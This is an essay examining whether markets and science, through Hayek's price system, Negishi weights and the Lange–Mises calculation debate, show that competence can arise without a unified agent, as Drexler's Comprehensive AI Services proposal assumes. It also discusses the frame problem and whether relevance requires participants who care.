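# Markets and Scientific Communities as Precedents for Relevance without a Unified Agent

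## Relevance, concern and the argument from precedent

Markets and scientific communities solve problems that nobody in them could solve alone, and no one directs the whole. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer that if a market can cope with a changing world without having a goal, perhaps a large collection of AI tools could too, with no single AI that wants anything. This is the argument from precedent.

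A unified agent is a single system whose choices serve one consistent set of goals. A goal-free composition is a whole built from parts that have no goals of their own. Open-ended competence is the ability to find and deal well with problems that nobody specified in advance.

Critics of the argument reply that markets and science work only because the people in them care about something. A trader wants money, and a chemist wants an answer or a prize. If these people were replaced with parts that care about nothing, the critics argue, nothing would steer the whole toward what matters. The dispute is therefore about relevance, meaning which facts, options or questions, out of indefinitely many, bear on the task at hand. People handle relevance so easily that the problem went unnoticed until an attempt to build it into machines failed.

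### The cup, the spoon and the bomb

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that has to take a tea-cup from a cupboard. The robot keeps a file of sentences about the world, such as where the cup and the tea-pot are, the room temperature and today's date. Once it has lifted the cup, the sentence about the cup's location is out of date, but those about the tea-pot and the temperature are still true. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved as well. A person gets this right without noticing, but the robot needs some way to find the sentences its action affects, including the one about the spoon, every time it moves its arm.

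John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, and they meant a narrow problem in formal logic. A rule that describes what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same. For example, rules about moving and painting things do not imply that a red cup is still red after someone moves it, so the programmer has to add that separately. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, M actions and N properties require nearly M × N extra rules, or close to 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties. Logicians have since found workable ways to state a general default that things stay the same unless something changes them, and the narrow problem is more or less solved.

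Philosophers borrowed the name for a bigger problem. The default only helps a robot that already knows which things its action did change. Checking only what is relevant is difficult because relevance depends on the job. If the robot moves a cup to make tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup. If it makes the same movement to clean the cupboard, the physical facts are the same, but the bare patch of shelf where the cup stood is what matters. The philosopher Jerry Fodor added that nothing limits in advance what might turn out to bear on what, and compared this to science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere.

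*Cognitive Wheels* (1984), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives the best-known illustration. It imagines a robot called R1, which learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't infer that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of whatever it plans. It has just established that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. Their next robot, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant, but it is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

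R1's "only task was to fend for itself", and the battery was its own energy supply. R1 therefore had a stake in the outcome and a goal of looking after itself, but neither helped it notice the bomb. Anyone who thinks that caring is the missing ingredient has to explain what R1 lacked.

### What caring is supposed to add

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007) suggests an answer in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*. In the early decades of AI, Marvin Minsky proposed giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that a program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party. To do that, it needs another description to tell it which features identify the situation, then another to tell it when that description applies, and so on.

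Dreyfus, following Martin Heidegger, argues that adding goals or values to the file doesn't help, because a value attached to a fact is one more fact. Writing "for hammering" beside a hammer leaves out the nails, the half-built house and the skill of using the hammer. By the same reasoning, "protect the battery" gave R1 one more sentence to reason with, and R1 still had to work out what that sentence was relevant to.

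Dreyfus's alternative is that embodied beings meet a world already organised by their "needs, interests, and bodily capacities". Things draw a response from them before any sorting starts. He offers this as a possibility that AI researchers should consider, not as a proof. John Haugeland, the philosopher who nicknamed the old symbolic approach "Good Old Fashioned AI", said more bluntly that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn.

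Concern means that something matters to a participant for its own sake, so that things can go well or badly for the participant. R1 had a stake in the battery but, on Haugeland's view, no concern for it, since nothing could go badly for R1 in a way that R1 minded.

Enactivists, who treat cognition as something living bodies do, try to explain where concern comes from. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself from what it takes in, or it falls apart. Sugar is therefore good for it, whatever any observer thinks, and when it swims toward sugar it responds to something that matters to it, which enactivists call sense-making. The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-production alone yields only two conditions, alive and dead. For some living states to be better or worse than others, the organism must also register that it is drifting toward the limits of what it can survive, and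 do something about it.

The regress is a strong argument against a file of sentences with rules for consulting it, but it doesn't show that only a being with needs and interests can tell what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival account from Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, who proposed in 2005 that the brain has no central judge of relevance. On their account, many specialist processes work in parallel, each assessing separately what is relevant to the situation, and a shared workspace combines their contributions. That looks more like a market than like a mind consulting its values, although all the processes run inside one living animal.

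Dreyfus was also writing before large language models, which learn from text instead of looking up rules and easily handle the example of the spoon in the cup. A sceptic can answer that people who cared about tea and spoons wrote the text, so the models' ability to pick out what matters is second-hand. That may well be right, but it would also mean that a second-hand ability is enough for many purposes.

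And concern is clearly not sufficient. A bacterium has it, on the enactive account, and a bacterium can't do very much.

### The argument from precedent

Suppose the sceptics are right about individuals, and a lone machine without concerns could never sort what matters from what doesn't. Collectives still look awkward for them. Friedrich Hayek's account of prices and Michael Polanyi's of research both describe people attending to the right things with nobody setting the agenda. Spelled out, the argument runs:

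1. Markets and scientific communities have no unified agent.
2. Markets and scientific communities show open-ended competence.
3. So open-ended competence does not require a unified agent.
4. A system of goal-free parts merely lacks a unified agent, as markets and science do.
5. So a system of goal-free parts could show open-ended competence too.

The AI proposal nearest to this is Comprehensive AI Services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing stock of services, rather than the commonly pictured single, enormously capable agent pursuing one goal. The services include translation, image recognition, engineering design and, most important, the development of new services. The stock is general because it can keep growing to cover whatever is missing, so no single service needs to be general. In a London talk of the same title, Drexler (2018)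 said that agents "are not central, they are products". People will want some agents, such as self-driving cars, and the services can supply them, but they are not the source of progress.

Drexler thinks the case that the whole collection of services could turn into one big agent is very weak. There is no standard way to combine the aims of several agents into one. Game theory shows that rational agents can reach outcomes where one of them could be made better off without making the others worse off, which a single sensible agent would avoid. A client can also ask one service to propose a plan and a competitor to attack it, which isn't possible with a single agent.

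The proposal also contains something like an answer to the relevance problem. Deep-learning systems represent things as vectors, long lists of numbers that act as positions in a space where similar things lie close together. Drexler suggests placing tasks and services in one such space, so that the system can look for services near each incoming task. Each service covers a region of the space. If no service covers a task, a slower service trains a new tool for it, backed by still slower services that use more resources and do research. The lookup itself takes little computation. One algorithm that Drexler cites finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds.

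This solves the problem of matching a stated task to a tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a point about search engines that applies here. In a fraction of a second, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. The puzzle is how a system would work out that, of all things, it should be thinking about bananas and mandolins.

Drexler acknowledges that the tasks come from people. The services are "guided by concrete human goals", and Drexler's list of AI development tasks begins with modelling human concerns and interpreting human requests. In 2019 Drexler also expected that defining new search spaces and making the more fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time.

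The proposal can easily be read as an economy in which services are the firms, people are the final customers, and a single all-purpose superintelligence would be a global monopoly. Real economies don't collapse into one monopoly, partly because it is often cheaper to buy a specialist's work than to do everything in house. Drexler expects AI services to stay divided for similar reasons. The comparison helps intuition, but it does not show that Drexler arrived at the proposal by thinking about economies, or that specialists would keep their advantage at every level of intelligence.

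Drexler's own precedent is the organisation. The 2019 report observes that today's superhuman abilities belong to structured organisations with a division of labour, and cites Adam Smith's pin-makers. A later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, relies more on institutions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarised twenty-seven of Drexler's articles for it, and Drexler steered and edited the result. In the essay, planning teams draft alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operating units carry out bounded jobs and monitors report problems. In such an undertaking, "no unified agent controls the whole, yet human-built spacecraft reach the Moon." AI systems could take over most of these roles, but humans, advised by AI systems, would still choose among plans.

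The Moon programme is a good example but an awkward one, because a government chose its goal. Nobody in the programme understood all of it, but it had a set destination, which a market lacks. The essay also counts the "personal agendas and ambitions" of human staff as a drawback that AI components could avoid. For the sceptics, those agendas and ambitions are what drive the programme.

### The gap

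The argument is right that if markets and science are competent without a unified agent, then competence doesn't require one. The word "merely" in the fourth step is a mistake, because a goal-free composition lacks participants who want anything as well as a unified agent. Markets and scientific communities are full of such participants, so they don't show that a system can be competent when none of its parts has goals.

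As they stand, the precedents don't support the conclusion, though it may still be true. They don't show that the sceptics are right either. Everyone in every successful market has cared about something, but everyone in those markets has also had lungs, and a shared feature isn't necessarily one that markets need. To learn whether caring makes a difference, one has to look at cases where it varies, such as those where participants follow rules without a stake, act at random, or are programs.

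The word "goal" is also used somewhat loosely. Drexler calls a self-driving car an agent because it plans and heads for a destination, but denies that it needs goals beyond a bounded job, done in bounded time with bounded resources. So the parts of Comprehensive AI Services are not strictly goal-free, since they have targets, but they have no concerns. A sceptic who says that nothing matters to them and a defender who says that they pursue their targets well may both be right.

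### Where ends could come from

If the parts have no ends of their own, the ends may still come from somewhere else. There are four places to look:

- The whole. A space programme has a destination and an army may have a war to win.
- The coordinating mechanism. An auctioneer can design the rules to raise as much money as possible, and the rules then push toward that result even if no bidder wants it.
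- The participants. The buyer wants tea and the chemist wants to know why the reaction failed.
- Outsiders, such as customers, designers or an environment. An environment wants nothing, but by letting some things survive and others fail it still settles what counts as success.

In this classification, Comprehensive AI Services describes a system that has no overall goal and whose parts have no concerns. Its ends come from customers outside the system. That makes the proposal much less radical than the bare argument from precedent. But if customers supply the ends, much of the competence may be theirs too, and a fair test would have to count them as part of the system.

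Three questions follow, and they apply to every case, human or artificial.

1. Where do its ends come from?
2. What is lost if the participants have none of their own?
3. Can it take up problems that nobody specified?

The question about ends requires looking beyond the obvious actors, because ends can also come from a rule or from a designer who takes no part. The question about loss can be answered by keeping the rules the same, replacing the participants with ones that have no aims, and seeing what gets worse. A system might lose very little on one kind of task and nearly everything on another.

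The question about unspecified problems is the hardest to test, because a designer may always have specified more than anyone remembers. A robot that fetches a cup on request clearly doesn't pass. A robot that noticed the milk had gone off and realised someone would want to know before the tea was poured would come closer, unless somebody had told it to check the milk.

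## The price system: Hayek's tin market

In 1945, economists were debating whether a central authority could plan a whole economy. Friedrich Hayek thought that the planners and many of his fellow economists had misunderstood the problem (*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, 1945).

Hayek pointed out that no single mind knows every resource in a country, everything people could make from those resources and how much they want each result. The knowledge is in pieces, some of which contradict each other, and each person holds only a few. He accepted that a mind with all this knowledge could calculate the best use of the resources. He also accepted the economists' condition for that best use, which is that any two goods must trade off against each other at the same rate in all their uses. If a ton of tin does the work of two tons of aluminium in one factory and of three in another, both factories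 can gain by swapping metal.

Hayek had in mind ordinary, practical knowledge. A shipper makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. Somebody knows of a machine that stands idle, or of surplus stock that could tide a customer over. This knowledge doesn't get into statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. It also goes out of date quickly. When one supplier fails to deliver, for example, another has to step in at once.

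So the decision belongs with the "man on the spot", who can act before the chance has gone. But knowing his own factory is not enough, because his plans have to fit in with those of thousands of people he has never met.

### Which distant events matter

Hayek asks which events beyond a person's own view bear on their decision, and how much they need to know about those events. Dennett's robots could not answer this question. Hayek thinks it is hard for much the same reason Fodor gave when writing about science. "There is hardly anything that happens anywhere in the world", Hayek writes, that might not affect what the person ought to do.

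Hayek answers that the person needs to know almost nothing about the events themselves. A manufacturer doesn't need to know why screws of one size have become scarce, or why paper bags are easier to get than canvas ones. It is enough to know how much harder each thing has become to get, compared with the other things the manufacturer uses or makes. The price of each good conveys this in a single number.

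Hayek illustrates this with tin. In his example, a new use for tin has arisen somewhere in the world, or a source of tin has been lost. Users of tin don't need to know which. They see a higher price and use less. A few people who know the cause move tin to where it is now most wanted, others fill the gap this leaves, and the effect spreads to tin's substitutes, to the substitutes for those, and to everything made of tin. Tens of thousands of people economise without being ordered to, and perhaps only a handful know why tin became scarce. Hayek compares people who respond to prices in this way to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

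Hayek says the signal goes "only to those concerned", meaning the people whose business the change affects. This is a much weaker idea than Haugeland's giving a damn. Anyone can look up the price of tin, but canners do so because they already know that cans need tin, and hairdressers don't bother. Much of the sorting into concerned and unconcerned therefore happens before the price signal arrives, when people decide what business to be in.

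Hayek overstates his claim that the cause of a tin shortage doesn't matter. It doesn't matter to a canner deciding how much tin to use this week, but it matters a good deal to one deciding whether to rebuild the factory for aluminium, since a flooded mine may reopen in a month and a new use for tin may last for decades. Today's price is the same in both cases. A price for delivery next year would help, if there is one, but the canner still has good reason to find out why tin is scarce.

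### Ten units, then seven

A small example shows what the price depends on. Suppose three firms buy tin, and each has a private value, which is the most it would pay for a unit. The solder maker wants 4 units and values them at $50 each, the canner wants 3 at $30, and the toymaker wants 3 at $12. Supply starts at 10 units and falls to 7.

| Buyer | Units wanted | Private value per unit | Gets, supply 10 | Gets, supply 7 | Gets, supply 7, if the toymaker's value is $60 |
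|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | 4 | $50 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Canner | 3 | $30 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Toymaker | 3 | $12 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Price that clears the market | | | up to $12 | $12 to $30 | $30 to $50 |

When 10 units are on sale, buyers want exactly that many at any price up to $12. Suppose the price is $10. If supply falls to 7, buyers still want 10 units at that price, so the price rises. Once it passes $12, the toymaker stops buying, and the other two buyers want exactly 7 units.

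The toymaker gave up 3 units and lost $36 of value. The canner would have lost $90 by giving up the same amount, and the solder maker $150. The tin therefore came from the use where the loss was smallest, although no firm knew the others' figures. Hayek's remark that the cause of the scarcity doesn't matter holds exactly here. If the mine had kept producing 10 units and an electronics firm had arrived wanting 3 of them at $60, the three old buyers would have had 7 units left between them, and the price would have settled in the same range.

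The price also gives the toymaker a reason to act, or a stake in the terms used earlier. A toymaker who keeps buying at $20 a unit loses $8 on each one. In *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, the economist Samuel Bowles stresses this side of Hayek's argument, in which a price is both a message about scarcity and a motive to respond to it. A bulletin announcing "tin is scarcer" would contain only the message, and the toymaker could ignore it without losing money.

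If the toymaker would instead pay $60, perhaps because collectors now want tin soldiers, and the mine, the factories and the 7 units stay the same, the canner drops out at a price somewhere between $30 and $50. The physical shortage is the same, but a change in what somebody wants has shifted it from the toymaker to the canner.

Finally, suppose the mine, the factories and the board showing the prices remain, but nobody prefers having tin to not having it, or prefers one use of it to another. A price then has nothing to reflect. Seven units aren't a shortage, since a shortage means that somebody wanted more. An official could hand out the tin by lot, and nothing inside this market would make the result bad.

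So prices transmit relevance that the participants supply. The properties of tin don't determine whether the toymaker or the canner should cut back. Hayek explains that even a single mind running a small economy would need an index for each scarce resource, and that this index "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing" but depends on the whole set of ends and means.

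### Whose valuations?

The canner's $30 bid comes from what grocers will pay for canned peaches, not from a feeling about tin, and the grocers' price comes from what shoppers will pay. A program could bid $30 on the canner's behalf and the tin would go to the same place. Hayek's later book *Law, Legislation and Liberty* gives the example of a manufacturer who makes shoes because dozens of traders will buy them, not because he knows that Jones needs them. The traders buy because they or their retailers expect thousands of customers like Jones.

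Only Jones in this chain needs shoes. Everyone else has a stake in the outcome, which is enough for the price to work. The example shows that the uses of tin must get their ranking from somewhere, and in human markets the ranking begins with people who want to eat peaches and keep their feet dry. It doesn't prove that every participant in a market must care about something.

Intermediaries such as the canner still have to work out what tin is worth to them. Hayek criticised the economist Joseph Schumpeter for writing that consumers, by valuing finished goods, also value the materials that go into them. A shopper who wants peaches has no opinion about tin. The canner reaches $30 by combining the price of canned peaches with this month's costs of steel, labour and fruit, which takes local knowledge the shopper lacks. The value of tin would follow automatically from shoppers' wishes only for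 a mind that already knew all the conditions of supply.

The example also shows that prices reflect how much buyers can pay as well as how much they need something. When the toymaker's figure went from $12 to $60, the price rose in the same way whether children had come to treasure the toys or the collectors happened to be rich. The canner's customers may be families who live on canned food and can't pay more. Even if their need were far greater than the collectors', the canner would still drop out at $35.

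Hayek described the economic problem as making the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". This slightly obscures the fact that, although each person knows how important tin is compared with their other wants, nobody in the story knows how important the family's dinner is compared with the collector's soldier. Prices rank these uses by how much money people would part with, which matches their relative importance only if a dollar means about the same to everyone.

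Hayek conceded the point in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, writing that the market reconciles competing ends "without, however, assuring that the more important comes before the less important". He also granted that judging importance by the price offered is circular, because how much people can offer depends on their incomes, which the market also sets. His defence was that a society without an agreed ranking of needs has no other standard of importance to apply. That is a fair reply to someone who calls the market's ranking a mistake, but it will be less satisfying to someone who holds that the family's need is plainly greater.

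### An order without a purpose

All the ends in the tin market belong to participants or their customers, but the market as a whole might still have an end of its own. The 1945 article encourages this idea by making the market sound like a mind. It compares prices to the values one person uses to coordinate the parts of a plan, and says that the market arrives at a solution a single all-knowing mind might have reached.

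In the later book Hayek rejects the idea and partly blames the word "economy" for it. A household, a farm or a firm is an economy in the strict sense because someone ranks its ends and allots its resources to them according to one plan. A market order is a network of many such economies and has no ranking of ends of its own. He proposes calling it a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb that meant both to exchange and to turn an enemy into a friend.

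A catallaxy works because trade doesn't require agreement about purposes. Two people who want different things from the same goods can both gain by swapping, and the more their needs differ, the more likely they are to gain. They only have to share rules about who owns what and how ownership passes by consent. People in a market regularly help bring about ends they would disapprove of if they knew about them. They needn't be selfish, either, and a charity buys blankets at the same prices as a hotel.

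Hayek says such a society is "merely means-connected and not ends-connected", and he counts this as a virtue. A society that has to agree on its ends must fight over them, and it loses whatever its members would have discovered by pursuing aims the majority thought foolish. He also attributes the market's flexibility to this lack of shared ends. Nobody knows in advance what people will want or what will go wrong, so the best policy is to maintain a "multi-purpose instrument" that may never be ideal for the current situation but copes with many different ones, including very unlikely ones.

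Hayek's idea of a multi-purpose instrument comes close to a definition of open-ended competence, and it is his strongest support for the argument from precedent. A collection of AI services is supposed to be general in the same way, since it could serve many purposes without having any. But Hayek's order improves the chances of "any person picked out at random" of achieving that person's own purposes, and without such people it wouldn't improve anything.

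### Negishi's weighted sum

Mathematical economists sometimes write the market into their equations as if it were an agent. In *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, Gerard Debreu (1975) set out a proof that a competitive economy has an equilibrium, meaning a set of prices at which supply matches demand for every good. In one version of the proof, the agents are the consumers, the producers and "the impersonal market", which sets the prices. Whenever people want more than there is, the market agent picks the prices that make the excess as expensive as possible. If tin is the good in shortest supply, it sets the price of every other good to zero.

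This agent has an aim of a sort, but the aim has nothing to do with who needs the tin, and nobody in a real market holds the job. Theorists who assume that every trader takes prices as given have, in fact, no account of who changes them. (The economist Oskar Lange proposed giving the task to an actual planning board.)

A result by the economist Takashi Negishi comes closer to giving the market a goal. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where utility is a number for how well off a person is. In symbols, the equilibrium maximises

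α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

subject to the available resources and technology. The weight αᵢ on each person is inversely proportional to that person's marginal utility of income, which is how much better off one more dollar would make them.

Suppose Ann has $90 and Ben has $10, and each one's utility is the logarithm of what they have to spend. An extra dollar is then worth 1/90 to Ann and 1/10 to Ben. The weights are the inverses of these values, scaled to sum to one, so Ann's is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1. Dividing $100 between them to maximise 0.9 log(Ann's share) + 0.1 log(Ben's share) gives Ann $90 and Ben $10, which is where they started. Equal weights would give them $50 each.

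In this sense the market does maximise something, but with nine times as much weight on Ann as on Ben. This generalises the tin example's point about ability to pay.

Whether the weighted sum of people's utilities amounts to a goal depends on where the weights come from. Negishi's proof starts with arbitrary weights and finds the allocation that maximises the sum, along with a set of prices. At those prices, some people would be spending more than their income and others less, so the next step lowers the weights of the overspenders and raises those of the underspenders. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights leaves everyone exactly within budget, and the allocation that goes with it is the competitive equilibrium.

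The weights are an output of the calculation, so nobody can use the market's goal to predict what the market will do without first working out the equilibrium. The goal also changes when a trader loses wealth, whereas a person's values would not normally change because of someone else's loss. If Ann lost half her money, the weights would shift to about 0.82 and 0.18.

Some models that estimate the best price for carbon emissions use Negishi weights, partly because with equal weights they would recommend huge transfers from rich countries to poor ones, which the modellers thought unrealistic. Simon Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, ran one such model with each set of weights, allowing no transfers. The best single worldwide carbon price for 2025 was about 15% higher with equal weights than with Negishi weights. When the price could differ between regions, total emissions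 were 21% lower with equal weights.

Most of the rise in the single price is due to Africa, the region that climate change harms most and whose population is growing fastest. Under Negishi weights, its losses count for very little. Lang describes Negishi weighting as "one dollar, one vote" and the alternative as, roughly, "one person, one vote". Defenders of the weights can reply that they are simulating how markets behave, not recommending anything. But market behavior is what matters for the precedent, and a market that responds to harms in proportion to the victims' income tracks a particular kind of relevance, one that depends on wealth.

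### Total demand that looks like nobody's

Negishi's result concerns one equilibrium at a time, but a unified agent must also be consistent across situations. Someone who buys basket x when they could afford basket y shouldn't, with the same tastes, buy y on another day when they can afford x. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. Every textbook consumer obeys it, but a group of such consumers can violate it.

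It need not. In 1972 Hugo Sonnenschein, in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, began a series of results that Rolf Mantel and Debreu completed two years later. They concern excess demand, which is what people want to hold at given prices minus what they already own. Write z(p) for the total over all people at a list of prices p. The market clears when z(p) = 0. If every consumer is well behaved, then:

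- z is continuous, so small changes in prices cause small changes in demand;
- p · z(p) = 0, since what people want to buy has the same value as what they have to sell;
- z(p) stays the same if every price doubles, since only relative prices count.

Debreu proved that these are the only restrictions. For any function that meets the three conditions, there is an economy of ordinary consumers whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above some minimum, and the minimum can be as close to zero as one likes. The weak axiom isn't among the three conditions, so consumers who are each consistent can together choose x over y in one situation and y over x in another, which no single consumer with stable goals could do.

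Alexis Toda and Kieran Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, give an example with two people and two goods. Both people own the same amount of each good. One puts 90% of the weight on the first good and 10% on the second, and the other does the reverse. If utility is logarithmic, there is one equilibrium, in which the goods trade one for one. If utility is quadratic and flattens out as people get more, there are three equilibria. Solving the equations gives prices for the second good of about 0.31, 1 and 3.25 units of the first.

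At a price of 3.25, the person who wants mostly the first good does very well by selling a little of the second for a lot of the first. At 0.31, the other person does well in the same way, with the goods reversed. Their tastes and possessions don't determine which price will prevail.

The economist Alan Kirman (1992) used these theorems in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* to attack the common practice in macroeconomics of modelling a whole country's consumers as one "representative" person who maximises one utility function. Kirman argued that this practice has no plausible justification and that individual rationality doesn't add up to collective rationality. Kirman and Koch proved that total demand can behave strangely even when everybody has identical tastes and almost the same income.

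He also describes an example by Michael Jerison that is more troubling than the theorem. Jerison constructed two people whose combined purchases match those of one consistent consumer in every situation, so this pair does behave like a unified agent. That imaginary consumer prefers situation a to situation b, but both people in the pair prefer b to a. An observer who inferred the pair's goals from its behaviour would get a coherent answer that both people would disagree with.

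Negishi's theorem is consistent with the theorems on total demand, as Kirman explains. It is always possible to invent an individual whose best choice coincides with an efficient equilibrium, but that individual matches society only at that one point. After a change in policy or supply, the invented individual and the real economy will generally respond differently, and someone would have to invent a new one. The market has a goal at each moment, in the thin sense that its result is the best by some weighting, but in general that goal does not stay the same.

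Total demand does behave like one person's if everyone spends in the same proportions whatever their income, or if everyone's share of total income is fixed and each person's spending on every good rises in proportion to their income. Ann and Ben's weights would stay at 0.9 and 0.1 for as long as their shares of income stayed the same. Kirman thinks that few economists would find such assumptions plausible. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, also require the representative to share the structure of the population's preferences. They find that this is possible only if people's utility is linear in what they get, so that a tenth loaf of bread pleases them as much as the first.

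However, the theorems establish what could happen but not how often it does. Toda and Walsh admit that their parabola is a peculiar shape for anyone's tastes, and actual populations may be far from the worst case. The first step of the argument from precedent, that markets have no unified agent, is therefore safe as a general claim, though a particular market could come close to having one by accident.

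Kirman mentions the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont's finding that if people's tastes vary widely enough, total demand becomes orderly and there is a single, stable equilibrium. The result requires only that people stay within their budgets, not that they maximise anything. Some of the order in a market may therefore come from the variety of buyers and their limited budgets rather than from anyone's good judgement. Experiments with random traders test this possibility directly.

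## Managers who follow price rules without a stake: the socialist calculation debate

The canner in the tin market bids $30 based on the price of peaches, and a program could place the same bid. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed running a whole economy in a similar way. The state would own the factories, and their managers would follow a few rules for responding to prices and keep none of the profit. Lange was answering the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who had argued that without private owners, no one could work out what was worth making.

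### Steel or concrete

Mises made this argument in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Socialists had recently come to power in Vienna, and Mises's former classmate Otto Neurath wanted planners to manage production in physical quantities, without money.

Suppose these planners need a bridge. They can build it with 400 tons of steel and 9,000 hours of work, or with 1,500 tons of concrete and 6,000 hours. An engineer can confirm that either bridge would stand up, but not which one wastes less. Nobody can add tons to hours unless each has a price, and the price of steel reflects what its other users would give for it. If the state owns all the steel, nobody buys or sells it, so it has no price, and the planners can't tell which of the technically possible projects are worth doing.

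Mises's argument doesn't depend on people being selfish, because even a country full of unselfish people would not know which bridge to build. As Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) explain in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, he was willing to grant his opponents a "new socialist man" who would work for the community without wanting any extra reward.

Some socialists hoped to calculate the missing prices with equations. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had already calculated that an economy of 100 people and 700 goods would require 70,699 equations, and thought the only practical way to solve them was to observe the market's solution. A modern computer could solve that many, but someone would still have to supply the data. The British economist H. D. Dickinson, who thought two or three thousand equations would be enough, dropped the idea because the data would keep changing.

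### Lange's rules

Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, accepted that planners need prices, but denied that they need a market in machines and raw materials to get them. In his scheme, people spend their incomes as they like and choose their own jobs. A Central Planning Board sets the prices of the materials and equipment that factories use. Bradley (1981), in *Market Socialism*, sets out the rules:

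1. Managers produce at the lowest possible average cost. If another dollar spent on steel would yield three more screws and another dollar spent on machine time would yield two, the manager moves money from machine time to steel until the difference disappears.
2. Managers expand output until marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit, equals the price. If successive boxes of screws cost $8, $9, $10 and $11 to make and the price is $10, the factory makes three boxes.
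3. The board raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus.

Managers also have to treat the board's prices as fixed. The board starts from historical prices and makes small adjustments. Lange considered this the same trial and error that a competitive market uses, only faster. In effect, the board replaces Debreu's "impersonal market."

The rules work on the tin example. When supply falls to 7 units, the board sees a shortage and raises the price from $10 to $11, then $12, then $13. At $13, the toymaker's manager stops ordering. The tin ends up where it did before, though none of the managers stood to gain or lose money.

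In this economy, shoppers decide what is worth making, and the board decides how much the country should save and invest. The managers don't set these ends and only have to pass the shoppers' valuations back to the mines and mills, as the canner did. This is a strong reply to Mises's argument about prices, at least for factories that know their own costs in an economy that changes slowly.

### The process nobody has found

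Hayek's answer to Lange and Dickinson appeared in 1940, and he later reprinted it in *Individualism and Economic Order*. Much of it concerns how slowly the board would adjust prices. The board can change a price only after firms have reported a shortage and officials have checked the reports, and it has to set one price for a whole class of goods, whatever their quality or location. So managers can't use their knowledge of special bargains and local advantages, as the shipper with the half-empty steamers does. Ships, buildings and much heavy machinery are made to order, so they have no standing price for the board to adjust.

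Mises had a related objection. Trial and error works well for finding a lost wallet, because the wallet stays where it is and its owner will recognise it. But the right price for tin changes while the board is looking for it, and nothing marks it as the right one. Bradley adds that one wrong price can make another look right. If aluminium is too expensive, some of its users switch to tin, and the board may then see supply match demand at a tin price that is also too high.

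These are difficulties in coordinating what people already know. Hayek's objection to the lowest-cost rule goes further, though he grants that Lange's managers would be "as capable and as anxious to produce cheaply" as the average capitalist.

Suppose a manager makes 10,000 boxes of screws a year and knows two processes. Process A costs $10 a box and process B costs $12, so she follows the rule and uses A. A third process, C, would cost $7, but nobody has thought of it yet. The board has set the price at $10, and customers buy exactly what the factory makes, so there is no shortage or surplus. Lange's system therefore gives no sign that the factory is wasting $30,000 a year.

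If the manager somehow learned of C, the rules would require her to adopt it and expand output. The board would then see a surplus and cut the price, and screws would end up at $7. Lange's rules are therefore good for choosing among known options and spreading the best one, but nothing in them makes her look for C.

Hayek thought that economists had come to treat costs as known facts. In his view, someone has to discover the cheapest method, sometimes almost daily, and often that person isn't the one running the existing plant. In a competitive market, an outsider who thinks of method C can open a workshop, sell screws at $9 and take the manager's customers. When the board fixes the price, the outsider can't undercut anyone and has to persuade the board that C is cheaper before trying it. The board then has to do the entrepreneur's job of judging every such proposal.

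The obstacle here is that newcomers are shut out, which has little to do with the manager's lack of a stake. Lange could have let newcomers start factories and propose their own prices. But the board would then have had to decide which of them should get buildings and steel, and Hayek thought that difficulty was at least as bad.

### Noticing

In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek argued that discovery is the whole point of competition. A race or poetry contest would be pointless if we knew the winner in advance, and rivalry between screw makers would add nothing if everyone knew the cheapest way to make screws. Witt's *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) points out that this tradition claims both that markets make the best use of knowledge scattered across society and that they are the best at creating new knowledge. Evidence for one claim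 isn't evidence for the other. The tin market supports only the first, because everyone in it already knows what tin is worth to them.

The economist Israel Kirzner argued that entrepreneurs make the discoveries. Econlib, an online economics library, describes his entrepreneur as someone who notices that a good sells for $10 in one place and $15 in another, and that moving it costs less than $5. This person needn't invent or make anything. Kirzner wrote in *Creativity and/or Alertness* that the entrepreneur he described in 1973 did the job simply by noticing earlier errors. The two prices may have been public for weeks. Once someone thinks of comparing them, the rest is arithmetic, but there are millions of prices to compare.

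Kirzner called the ability to notice such things alertness. *Discovery and the Deepself* quotes his claim that people "tend to notice that which it is in their interest to notice". Of everything in the calculation debate, this comes closest to the sceptics' claim about relevance. A person with no interest in the price gap is less likely to notice it, let alone act on it. On this view, Lange's manager fails to find C because she gains nothing from cheaper screws, so her mind is on other things.

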